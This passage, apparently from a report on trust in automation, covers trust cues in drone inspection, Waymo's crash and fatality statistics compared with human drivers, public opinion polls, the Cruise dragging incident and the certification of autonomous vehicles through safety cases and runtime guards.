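| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with an unhappy face | 20% | 37% | 62% |
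| Written sentence | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People without a cue hardly changed their behaviour, although they could hear the storm and see the reliability indicator drop. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots made better use of live information, but they were experts whose mistakes could stall the aircraft. All four cued groups inspected more by hand in the storm, but only the group with the written sentence did so statistically significantly more than the group without a cue. That group was also significantly better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them, though the differences in overall accuracy were not significant.

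The gain is about what we would expect from the change in behaviour. Manual inspections were right 86% of the time in the storm, so someone who inspected by hand 22% of the time would expect to be right 58% of the time (0.22 × 0.86 + 0.78 × 0.50). Inspecting by hand 63% of the time would raise that to 73%, and always doing so would raise it to 86%. The sentence therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement.

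It may have done so without changing anyone's trust. The sentence appeared just after people chose automatic inspection, and the only alternative was to inspect by hand, so they could have just learned to press the other button. Okamura measured choices and accuracy, which are what matter for finding potholes, but did not test whether people would judge the drone better once the cues stopped.

Okamura reports that the method also worked in two other experiments. One used changes in the weather to produce both overtrust and undertrust among 70 people, and the other had people share continuous control of a drone. Undertrust did less harm than overtrust in the inspection task. In a preliminary test, people inspecting by hand were right 83% of the time in good weather, compared with 88% for the machine. In bad weather, they were right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for the machine.

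The method is harder to apply on real roads because it needs good estimates of P_A and P_H. Okamura could set P_A by programming the weather. A car that fails to detect a stationary vehicle may overestimate its chance of success, and would give no cue when the driver most needs one. The car would also have to detect when P_H has fallen because the driver is drunk or tired. Drivers may also ignore the cues or learn to dismiss them, as Tesla drivers learned to silence attention warnings by nudging the wheel.

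### Training and statements of limits

Telling people about a machine's limits in advance avoids distracting them during the task. In the two studies reported in *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), drivers' trust in an automated car grew over their first interactions, fell after a malfunction and then recovered. In the second study, trust did not fall among drivers who had received fuller information beforehand. Their trust may have been well calibrated, since they already expected such a failure, or the information may have made them too forgiving. Trust ratings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

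Showing people a specific weakness of a system may be more useful than giving them general statistics. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave 418 people in the UK different introductions to an AI system that classified skin lesions. One introduction showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the system's prediction for the same lesion. Each person then judged 15 predictions. Only this introduction reliably affected how closely people's judgments of individual cases matched the system's performance. However, the cases people saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did.

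Judging more cases did not improve calibration, which is unsurprising because participants did not find out the correct diagnoses. The study relied on self-reports, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have acted differently on a prediction. Participants also struggled to separate their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or likely accuracy.

Carmakers usually state a system's limits in the owner's manual, but an older survey by Dikmen found that Tesla drivers looked online instead. Drivers who do read the manual may find it vague. The National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025) criticises the statement that adaptive cruise control keeps a car at "a safe distance", because people disagree about what is safe. It also criticises the statement that a system detects "objects", because this doesn't specify whether size,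 colour or shape matters. Ford's manual left out a crucial limit altogether.

Drivers can also forget what they read, as drivers in Beggiato's study forgot the limitations they never encountered on the road. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) proposes "capability onboarding", in which new users experience a robot's limits in structured sessions before they use it unsupervised. For a Level 2 car, this could mean a simulator session in which the car fails to brake for a stopped lorry, so that drivers learn about a rare failure without being put in danger. The idea is promising, but drivers could still forget the lesson after months of uneventful driving.

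Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, want schools to make calibrated trust an explicit goal of teaching machine learning. In one of their examples, pupils sort animal cards by hand, draw the sorting rules as a decision tree and then program them. The aim is for pupils to understand why a system makes mistakes. They cite a review of 126 school activities in which almost 60% of the entries on supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, involved little more than using a finished model or pressing buttons. They argue from earlier research that such teaching can improve trust, but did not test this on pupils. A driver also can't learn from a general education whether her own car stops for stationary vehicles.

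### Names, appearance and advertising

Buyers form expectations of a system before they see its manual or display. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) traced misuse of driving automation largely to drivers' preconceptions and concluded that better interfaces alone would not solve it. For example, a driver who believes her car drives itself may treat a warning to watch the road as a legal formality.

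Product names probably contribute to such beliefs, as critics of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" argued. In the IIHS survey described earlier, owners' comfort with treating a Level 2 car as self-driving varied widely between manufacturers. Names may explain some of that variation, but the survey cannot isolate their effect because the manufacturers' systems and customers also differ.

A robot's appearance can have a similar effect. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that makers of home robots use expressive faces, soft surfaces and carefully selected demonstration videos to build trust before people have seen what the robot can do. They cite a caregiving study in which a brief session with a soft gripper significantly increased people's trust in robots. But a soft surface may cover a strong motor, and a video of a robot folding one shirt gives little evidence of how often it drops one. Pagliarani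 and colleagues recommend matching a robot's appearance to its abilities, and cite evidence that people who start with low expectations are less disappointed and judge the robot more favourably. Because impressive demonstrations sell robots, companies have a commercial reason to make them look more capable than they are.

### Shared signals across robots

Each manufacturer designs its own ways of showing what a robot can do and when it is unsure. Pagliarani and colleagues argue for standardising these signals, as traffic signals are, so that people who have learned to judge one robot could apply that knowledge to the next. The case is strongest for people who get no training, such as a hospital visitor who meets a delivery robot in a corridor or a driver who rents an unfamiliar car. Standard signals would also give companies less freedom to choose cues that make their own products look good.

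A common signal could, however, spread misplaced trust as easily as well-founded trust. If an amber light meant "I may need help" on every robot, people who had learned to rely on it in a careful manufacturer's robots would also rely on it in a careless manufacturer's. Unlike a red traffic light, which gives the same instruction at every junction, a confidence signal makes a claim about a particular machine, and that claim can be false.

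Standardising the signal would therefore require standardising the evidence behind it. When a robot displays 80% confidence, for example, it should succeed about 80% of the time, and someone other than the manufacturer should check that it does. Pagliarani and colleagues also want developers to compare confidence estimates with observed accuracy. That test would not be enough by itself, because a robot that succeeds at 80% of its tasks could pass by displaying 80% for every task, which would not help people tell when it was about to fail.

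## The safety record of driverless cars and what the public believes

A confidence display helps a driver because she can take over when it shows low confidence. A passenger in a driverless (Level 4) car can't take over, so she needs to know how often such cars crash before she gets in. Waymo publishes enough data to show the crash rate of its own fleet on city streets, but not yet the rate of fatal crashes. Few residents of Los Angeles County, one of Waymo's main markets, seem to believe driverless cars are safe.

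### Comparing a robotaxi with human drivers

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. The number of crashes alone is misleading, because a growing fleet has more crashes even if each car drives as well as before.

It also matters whether researchers count crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has the same record as each of them, but it looks twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo, which gives this example on its safety hub, notes that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. The second figure is the right comparison for a single company's cars.

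Human drivers also report fewer of their crashes than robotaxi companies do. According to a federal estimate that Waymo uses, drivers don't tell the police about roughly 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Until June 2025, American rules made robotaxi companies report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Researchers can deal with this difference by raising the human figures to account for unreported crashes, looking only at severe crashes, which people usually report, or removing the trivial robotaxi crashes.

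A fair comparison also has to match the roads. Human drivers crash more often in dense city centres, where robotaxis do much of their driving, so comparing robotaxis with a national average would make them look worse than they are. The choice of human drivers matters too. The average driver's record includes crashes by people who were drunk or looking at a phone. If robotaxis have a better record than that, replacing average human driving with them would reduce crashes, but they may not drive better than a sober, attentive person.

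### Waymo's figures

Waymo's analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records. It excludes freeways for both. It weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes.

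| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | About 1,023 | About 182 | −82% |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | About 437 | About 80 | −82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
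| Injury crashes in which one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The adjustment for unreported injuries is the easiest part to question, because it applies a national estimate to five cities. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The airbag figures have no such adjustment and show an 82% reduction, the same as the adjusted injury figures.

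The serious-injury count is less certain because it relies on police reports that Waymo requests from public authorities, and a crash is recorded as "unknown" if its report has not arrived. Only three serious-injury crashes are recorded for Waymo, so one or two more would noticeably change the estimated reduction, though it would still be above 90%.

The analysis counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. This matters for rear-end collisions, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, because a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly could cause one without being legally at fault.

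The result has also been fairly stable as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 comparison of driverless and human crash types, reviews an earlier Waymo analysis that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The current method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo that covered 56.7 million miles.

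### What outsiders have checked

The most useful outside check comes from IIHS, the insurers' research group that studied partial automation. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had often filed several reports for the same crash, so these covered 977 incidents. The researchers then removed incidents that happened off public roads, involved a human driving, or weren't really crashes.

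The three researchers read the description of each of the 736 remaining robotaxi crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. They used this method instead of estimating how many crashes by human drivers go unreported. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the crashes. Two of the three had to agree on each case, and all three discussed any case where two did not agree.

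Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

| | Waymo's analysis, injury crashes | IIHS, police-reportable crashes | IIHS, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% | −81% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% | −76% |
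| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% | −77% |
| Austin | −84% | +3% | No Waymo injury crashes |
| All cities studied | −82% | −68% | −81% |

Austin's 3% increase comes from only two Waymo crashes, so it means very little. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put the figure at 1.27. Most of the gap probably comes from the area each covers, because IIHS averaged over a whole urban region and Waymo concentrated on the streets its cars use. Waymo also added unreported injuries, and the two figures cover different years. The choice of benchmark can therefore change the human rate fivefold in one city. Waymo does better than human drivers on either benchmark, but an advantage of 35% is very different from one of 90%, even allowing for the different crashes they count.

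Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, though this difference could be due to chance. In many of Waymo's remaining rear-end crashes, the other vehicle probably hit the robotaxi.

Robotaxis also drive many miles with nobody inside, so there are fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 crashes, 31 involved an empty Waymo, and 81% of those only damaged property, compared with 55% when someone was on board. Empty trips explain some of the reduction in injuries, but not the reduction in airbag deployments, because a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not it has passengers.

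Insurance claims offer a way to check safety without relying on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so the age of other people's cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

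None of these checks is fully independent, because Waymo supplies both the mileage and the crash descriptions, parts of which are often redacted. Waymo's record is still good evidence about its own cars, but it is almost no use for judging Tesla's or Zoox's. Other companies disclose even less. They must report crashes but not miles, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that this makes it impossible to know how often their cars crash.

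### Why deaths are harder to judge

Human drivers kill people so rarely per mile that even a very large fleet takes years to show whether it does better. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out the distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than r, a fleet has to drive far enough without a fatal crash for that chance to fall to 5%:

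n = −ln(0.05) / r

At a human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the required distance, n, is about 275 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a higher rate of 1.34 for 2022, which would reduce the distance to about 224 million miles because a higher rate is easier to beat.

Waymo's cars have driven nearly 275 million miles. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026) counts three fatal crashes involving them through August 2026 and notes that nobody has proved that a Waymo caused any of them. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, in what NBC Bay Area described as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then ran over and killed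 him (Boing Boing, 2025). In August 2026, another vehicle in Dallas struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Waymo, according to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026).

A fair comparison has to include fatal crashes in which the robotaxi was blameless, because the human statistics include blameless drivers whom somebody else hit. Each fatal crash then increases the distance the fleet must drive for a reliable comparison, because the calculation has to allow for the chance that the fleet was lucky to have so few.

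The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for driverless cars because it includes rural roads and freeways, and counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues recorded 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of city driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
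|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 135 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 580 million | 285 million |
| 3 | 710 million | 350 million |

Two of the three crashes fall within Waymo's 271 million miles, which leaves it just short of the 285 million needed on the better benchmark. Average human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance, and in two or fewer about 6% of the time by luck alone. The data are compatible with a fatal-crash rate anywhere from 96% below the human rate to about 20% above it. The calculation is rough because the human figures stop in 2024 and do not cover Atlanta, but it is consistent with Waymo's statement that it has not driven enough to test for a difference in deaths.

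Other evidence makes the upper end of that range unlikely. A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes could match humans on deaths only if those crashes were exceptionally lethal. Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, Waymo ran these simulations itself, and they cover only crashes that humans caused, while a machine may kill people in ways that no human driver would.

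### Failures that the average leaves out

On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Six days after the closure incident, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said Waymos had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action. The ban applies to both Waymo's commercial and driverless-testing permits.

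Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It then stopped driving on freeways everywhere. It had used them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. According to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California.

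The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, which excludes freeways and counts only crashes that hurt someone. If a car drives past cones at speed and misses the workers, the incident isn't counted in an injury rate. Regulators have good reason to act on near misses like this rather than wait for a crash, because people are standing in the road at a closure and could be hit.

Three cars making the same mistake in one place also points to a difference between fleets and human drivers. People misread a closure for individual reasons, such as tiredness or a glance at a phone, whereas cars with the same software tend to respond to the same cones in the same way until the company changes the software or routes them away from the closure.

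Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass each road closure and that each vehicle has a 1% chance of misreading it. If the mistakes are independent, about ten vehicles enter every closure. If instead all 1,000 have identical software that fails completely at one layout in a hundred, 99 closures have no intrusions and the hundredth has 1,000. The average is still ten per closure, but the second fleet has a spotless record until it meets the layout its software misreads. Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes, so calculations that treat every mile as an independent test, including the one for deaths, overstate the certainty of their results.

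Waymo's cars have repeated such an error before. In December 2023 two of them hit the same badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other, because both had misjudged which way it would move. Waymo updated the software across its fleet and later issued a recall, which for a driverless car often means a software update. Shared software has the advantage that one correction reaches every car, which is impossible with human drivers, but the correction has to work. By the end of November 2026 Waymo had issued two more safety recalls, according to Carscoops, and one of them still had no fix.

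Cars in a fleet can also fail together because they depend on the same remote staff. In December 2025, a fire at a San Francisco substation put out traffic lights across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dead lights as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and the requests came faster than the staff could answer. Cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing, sometimes several at the same junction. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, points out that Waymos crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights that night without a crash or an injury.

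Children are a particular concern. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. It was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones. On 9 October the agency opened a review covering about 1,000 cars. The agency lists no crashes and has not decided whether to investigate further. Without Tesla's mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether its cars speed past schools more or less often than human drivers do.

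### What the polls asked

Researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. Only 9% considered autonomous vehicles such as Waymo's safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Driverless rides did better on personal safety: 23% of respondents thought passengers in them were safe from crime and harassment, while only 17% thought the same of Uber and Lyft. Among women, the figures were 21% for driverless rides and 13% for Uber or Lyft.

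Other polls have asked how comfortable people are with self-driving vehicles. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were also uncomfortable, but that they tended to believe such cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. In the United States, Broderick's *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (2026) reported in October that people may be becoming more open to the technology, though many are not ready to hand over all of the driving. Assaad's *AI, or autonomous vehicles* reports an Australian survey in which 53% were not in favour of self-driving vehicles.

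These answers don't belong on one scale. A woman could feel uneasy about a car with no driver, believe it rarely crashes, and prefer it to a stranger's car late at night. In Lee and See's terms, the USC question about crashes comes closest to measuring a belief about performance, while comfort is nearer to the emotional side of trust, and none of the questions measures reliance.

Comparing riders with non-riders would help show whether riding in a driverless car changes people's minds. But only 5% of the USC sample, or about 64 people, had taken a driverless ride in the previous year, so a percentage for riders alone could easily be off by 12 points. Riders were also more likely to be young and to have a degree. If they trusted the cars more, it might be because people who already trusted the cars chose to ride.

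### Is the public wrong?

The Los Angeles result looks like undertrust. Waymo's cars there have 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by the company's count, and 77% fewer by IIHS's, yet fewer than one in ten residents call such cars safe from crashes. Trains and buses may well deserve a better rating than robotaxis, but residents also rated robotaxis below every kind of human-driven car, which is harder to defend.

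Caution is still warranted because the survey compared driverless cars with Uber and Lyft, and Waymo says that no public data exist on the crash rates of taxi or ride-hailing drivers, who may be better or worse than average. The USC researchers also could not tell whether people distrusted the technology or the other drivers around it. People who fear that another driver will hit their Waymo have some reason to, since that kind of crash has fallen least.

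Britain's 73% is not enough to show undertrust. Waymo's figures come from five American cities with little snow, on streets the company chose and mapped in advance, so they are weak evidence of how a driverless car would perform in Leeds. The term "self-driving cars" also covers vehicles from several companies, most of which publish no mileage. People who have to judge these cars as a group, without knowing which company's car they will encounter, are right to trust them less than the best one deserves.

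The problem with public trust in driverless cars seems to be that it doesn't distinguish enough between fleets and driving conditions, more than that it is too high or too low on average. A well-informed person would trust a Waymo more on a Phoenix street than at a freeway construction site, and would suspend judgment about a fleet with no published mileage. Polls that ask about driverless cars in general can't show whether people make these distinctions.

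### The argument that delay costs lives

Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues that the public demands perfection from machines while tolerating far worse from people. If the day of the San Francisco blackout was an average one, about 115 Americans died that day in crashes with human drivers. He attributes part of the double standard to nearly every driver's belief that they are better than average, which leads people to compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves. Responding to the IIHS study, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association also complained that the public demands perfection from machines.

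Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles means about 43,000 deaths. If driverless cars did a tenth of that driving at half the human death rate, they would save about 2,100 lives a year, and each year of delay would mean that many more deaths. Waymo cites another RAND study, which modelled different release dates and found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

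The same calculation shows why uncertainty about deaths matters. If the cars' death rate were 20% above the human rate, the top of the range for Waymo, they would add about 900 deaths a year. The serious-injury figures make that unlikely for Waymo on the streets where it already operates, but they are weaker evidence about freeways, snow, or a company that has published no data. Quartz (2026) reports similar caution from analysts, who note that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. The case against delay therefore supports expanding a proven service in stages, but not trusting a company just because it promises to save lives.

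Some objections would remain even if the safety figures were certain. One is that pedestrians and cyclists never agreed to share the road with an experiment. They never agreed to share it with drunk drivers either, but the law forbids drunk driving and permits robotaxis. This objection is much weaker if robotaxis make these people safer, as Waymo's figures indicate. IIHS could not confirm this because it found only one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Its data were consistent with a cyclist crash rate anywhere from 62% below the human rate to more than three times it.

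People who drive for a living could lose their income to driverless cars, and a lower crash rate would not make up for that. Their loss is a reason for compensation or retraining, and perhaps for a slower rollout, but it is not evidence that the cars are dangerous. Someone who opposes robotaxis to protect drivers' jobs does not necessarily undertrust the cars.

Accountability has more to do with trust. Police can ticket or arrest a human driver who breaks the law, but a robotaxi has no one at the wheel. Under California's 2026 rules, police can cite driverless cars, and emergency officials can order a company to clear its fleet from an area within two minutes. The DMV can also restrict or suspend a permit, as it did on the freeways. These powers work only if companies tell regulators what happened.

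In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. It then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A Level 4 car is supposed to stop in a safe place after a crash, but this one did not detect that she was trapped underneath.

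Cruise left out of its first accounts to officials that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended the company's permits, accusing it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. It later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024. A software update could have corrected the pull-over manoeuvre, but the concealment did wider damage because the public knows how often robotaxis crash mainly from what their operators report.

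## How autonomous vehicles are certified

Certification is meant to establish that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use before the company puts it on the road and crash records begin to accumulate. In some countries the manufacturer declares this itself, and in others a public authority has to agree. The evidence ranges from a brake test to an audit of the whole company.

### Why learned software is hard to certify

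To certify a conventional part, engineers write down what it must do, study its design and test it. This works for a brake, because they can specify the stopping distance and understand how the brake achieves it. But engineers train much of a driverless car's software on examples instead of writing its rules. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that safety-critical computer systems must typically fail less than once in every billion times they are needed. Engineers justify claims of such reliability through a near-complete understanding of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for machine learning, because engineers arrive at its behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque.

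Nobody can write a complete specification for software that is trained to recognise pedestrians. A pedestrian may be pushing a bicycle, carrying a mattress or lying in the road, and no list of descriptions would cover everyone. The training examples take the place of the specification, and they have gaps that nobody has listed.

Testing alone can't make up for this, because the dangerous situations are too rare. By the same arithmetic as for fatal crashes, it takes about three million demands without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a million demands, and about three billion to show that it fails no more than once in a billion.

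Software updates make certification harder still, because test results apply only to the version tested. A fleet would need to drive at least 135 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it does no worse than human drivers in cities. At 10 million miles a month, that would take more than 13 months on one version, but the fleet might receive new driving software every month. The company can count miles from older versions only if it has grounds to believe that the changes did no harm. That is easy to argue for a corrected map, but harder for a retrained neural network, because retraining can alter its behaviour in situations that the engineers didn't mean to affect.

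### What the engineering standards ask

ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics or software. Engineers score each hazard on its severity (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (up to 4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid that harm (up to 3). A total of 10 puts the hazard in class D, which has the strictest requirements, 9 in class C, 8 in B and 7 in A.

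Removing the driver can change a fault's class. If a steering fault could kill someone in a situation that arises on most trips, but a driver could easily correct it, it scores 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which is class B. In a driverless car nobody can correct it, so it scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is class D. The standard's target for hardware in that class is less than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours.

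A car can also be dangerous when nothing has malfunctioned. The two Fords in the BlueCruise crashes did not respond to stationary vehicles at high speed because Ford had designed their cruise control that way, so an analysis limited to faults would not have revealed the hazard. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards of this kind, including those caused by misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. Engineers address known dangerous situations by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain. They also search for unknown ones and have to argue that those still undiscovered are rare enough. That argument would be weak if the latest 100,000 test miles revealed as many new hazards as the first 100,000.

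UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, addresses whether all this evidence shows that a vehicle is safe. It requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists topics the argument has to address but sets no pass mark for driving. An independent assessor checks the case, and the company has to keep collecting data that could prove its assumptions wrong. Analyses under the two ISO standards can serve as evidence in the safety case.

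### A safety case for a stopped vehicle at night

A company might design a driverless car for freeways at up to 65 miles an hour and claim that it will hit a vehicle stopped in its lane at night no more than once in a million encounters.

The argument begins with how far ahead the car must detect the obstacle. At speed v, with a delay t before braking and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is:

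d = vt + v² / (2a)

At 65 miles an hour, the car covers about 95 feet a second. With a half-second delay and a deceleration of 20 feet per second squared, it needs about 275 feet to stop on a dry road. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 13 feet per second squared, it needs about 400 feet. The maker can now divide the claim into steps.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
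|---|---|---|
| The car detects a stationary vehicle at least 400 feet away | Staged encounters at night, recordings from real roads | The staged vehicles may not resemble an overturned lorry or a car covered in mud |
| The software treats what it detects as an obstacle | Design review, tests at every permitted speed | Rules for ignoring bridges and signs may also exclude some vehicles |
| The car can stop within 400 feet | Brake tests on wet roads | Ice, worn tyres |
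| No single fault disables detection or braking | ISO 26262 analysis, tests with deliberate faults | Two faults at once |
| The steps above still hold after an update | Repeated tests, monitoring of the fleet | A change may matter only in a scene that no test contains |

The first step is the hardest to support because no company can stage three million night-time encounters. The maker might instead fit two detectors, one using cameras and the other using lidar, which measures distance with laser light. About 3,000 staged encounters without a miss would support the claim that a detector misses no more than one vehicle in 1,000. If both detectors meet that standard and their misses are independent, both will miss the same vehicle at most once in a million encounters, which is the rate the maker needs.

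However, the same conditions may cause both detectors to fail. In this example, 1% of encounters happen in heavy rain, where each detector misses one vehicle in 20.

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Each detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 1% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 400 |
| Everything else | 99% | About 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 4 million |
| All encounters | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 40,000 |

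Each detector still misses one vehicle in 1,000 on average, but the pair fails about 25 times as often as the maker claimed. Testing the detectors separately would not reveal this. The maker could exclude heavy rain from the car's domain, which would reduce the pair's failure rate to about one in four million. It would then need a separate claim, supported by evidence, that the car can recognise heavy rain before it meets a stopped vehicle.

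The safety case leaves some of these doubts unresolved, and the person who approves it has to decide whether they are small enough to accept. With a safety case, unlike a bare test result, she can see which assumptions she is accepting.

### Runtime guards

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building systems that need less trust in the learned parts. They prefer designs in which simpler components guard the complex ones while the system runs. For example, a neural network might choose the car's path and speed, while a small conventional program calculates the stopping distance and brakes if the gap ahead is shorter. Engineers can check such a program thoroughly, and may even be able to prove mathematically that it brakes whenever the measured gap is too short. If so, they can rule out speeds that are too high for that gap without understanding how the network chooses a speed.

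The proof doesn't cover vehicles that the car fails to detect. If the guard gets its data about the road from the same neural network as the rest of the car, and the network misses a stopped lorry, the guard calculates that the road is clear. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is difficult to build guards for self-driving cars that don't depend on machine learning to perceive other vehicles. They suggest using different kinds of sensors and software, several layers of protection, and very narrow operating domains, which they call "micro-ODDs".

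A separate guard's threshold for intervening can also be too high, as it was for Ford's emergency braking in the Philadelphia crash. Lowering the threshold would have caused more needless braking, which risks rear-end crashes. At Level 2 the driver is the final guard, but may need the car to warn that its vision has become unreliable. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, concerns whether Full Self-Driving gives that warning in time.

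The safest response to a failure is also less obvious for a car than for some other machines. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a train, which can respond to a failure by stopping. A car that stops in a freeway lane is in the same position as the stopped vehicle in the previous example, and a car that pulls over must detect what is around and beneath it. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco was performing a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer.

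Some failures happen even though every component does what its designers intended. Bloomfield and Rushby call these system failures and attribute many of them to defining the system too narrowly. The Waymos that stalled during the San Francisco blackout fit this description, since a safety case limited to the car would have left out the overloaded remote staff.

### Self-certification and the Cybercab

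In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA sets. No federal official has to approve a car before it goes on sale, but NHTSA investigates if a vehicle appears not to meet the standards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and there is no federal standard yet for how well an automated system drives.

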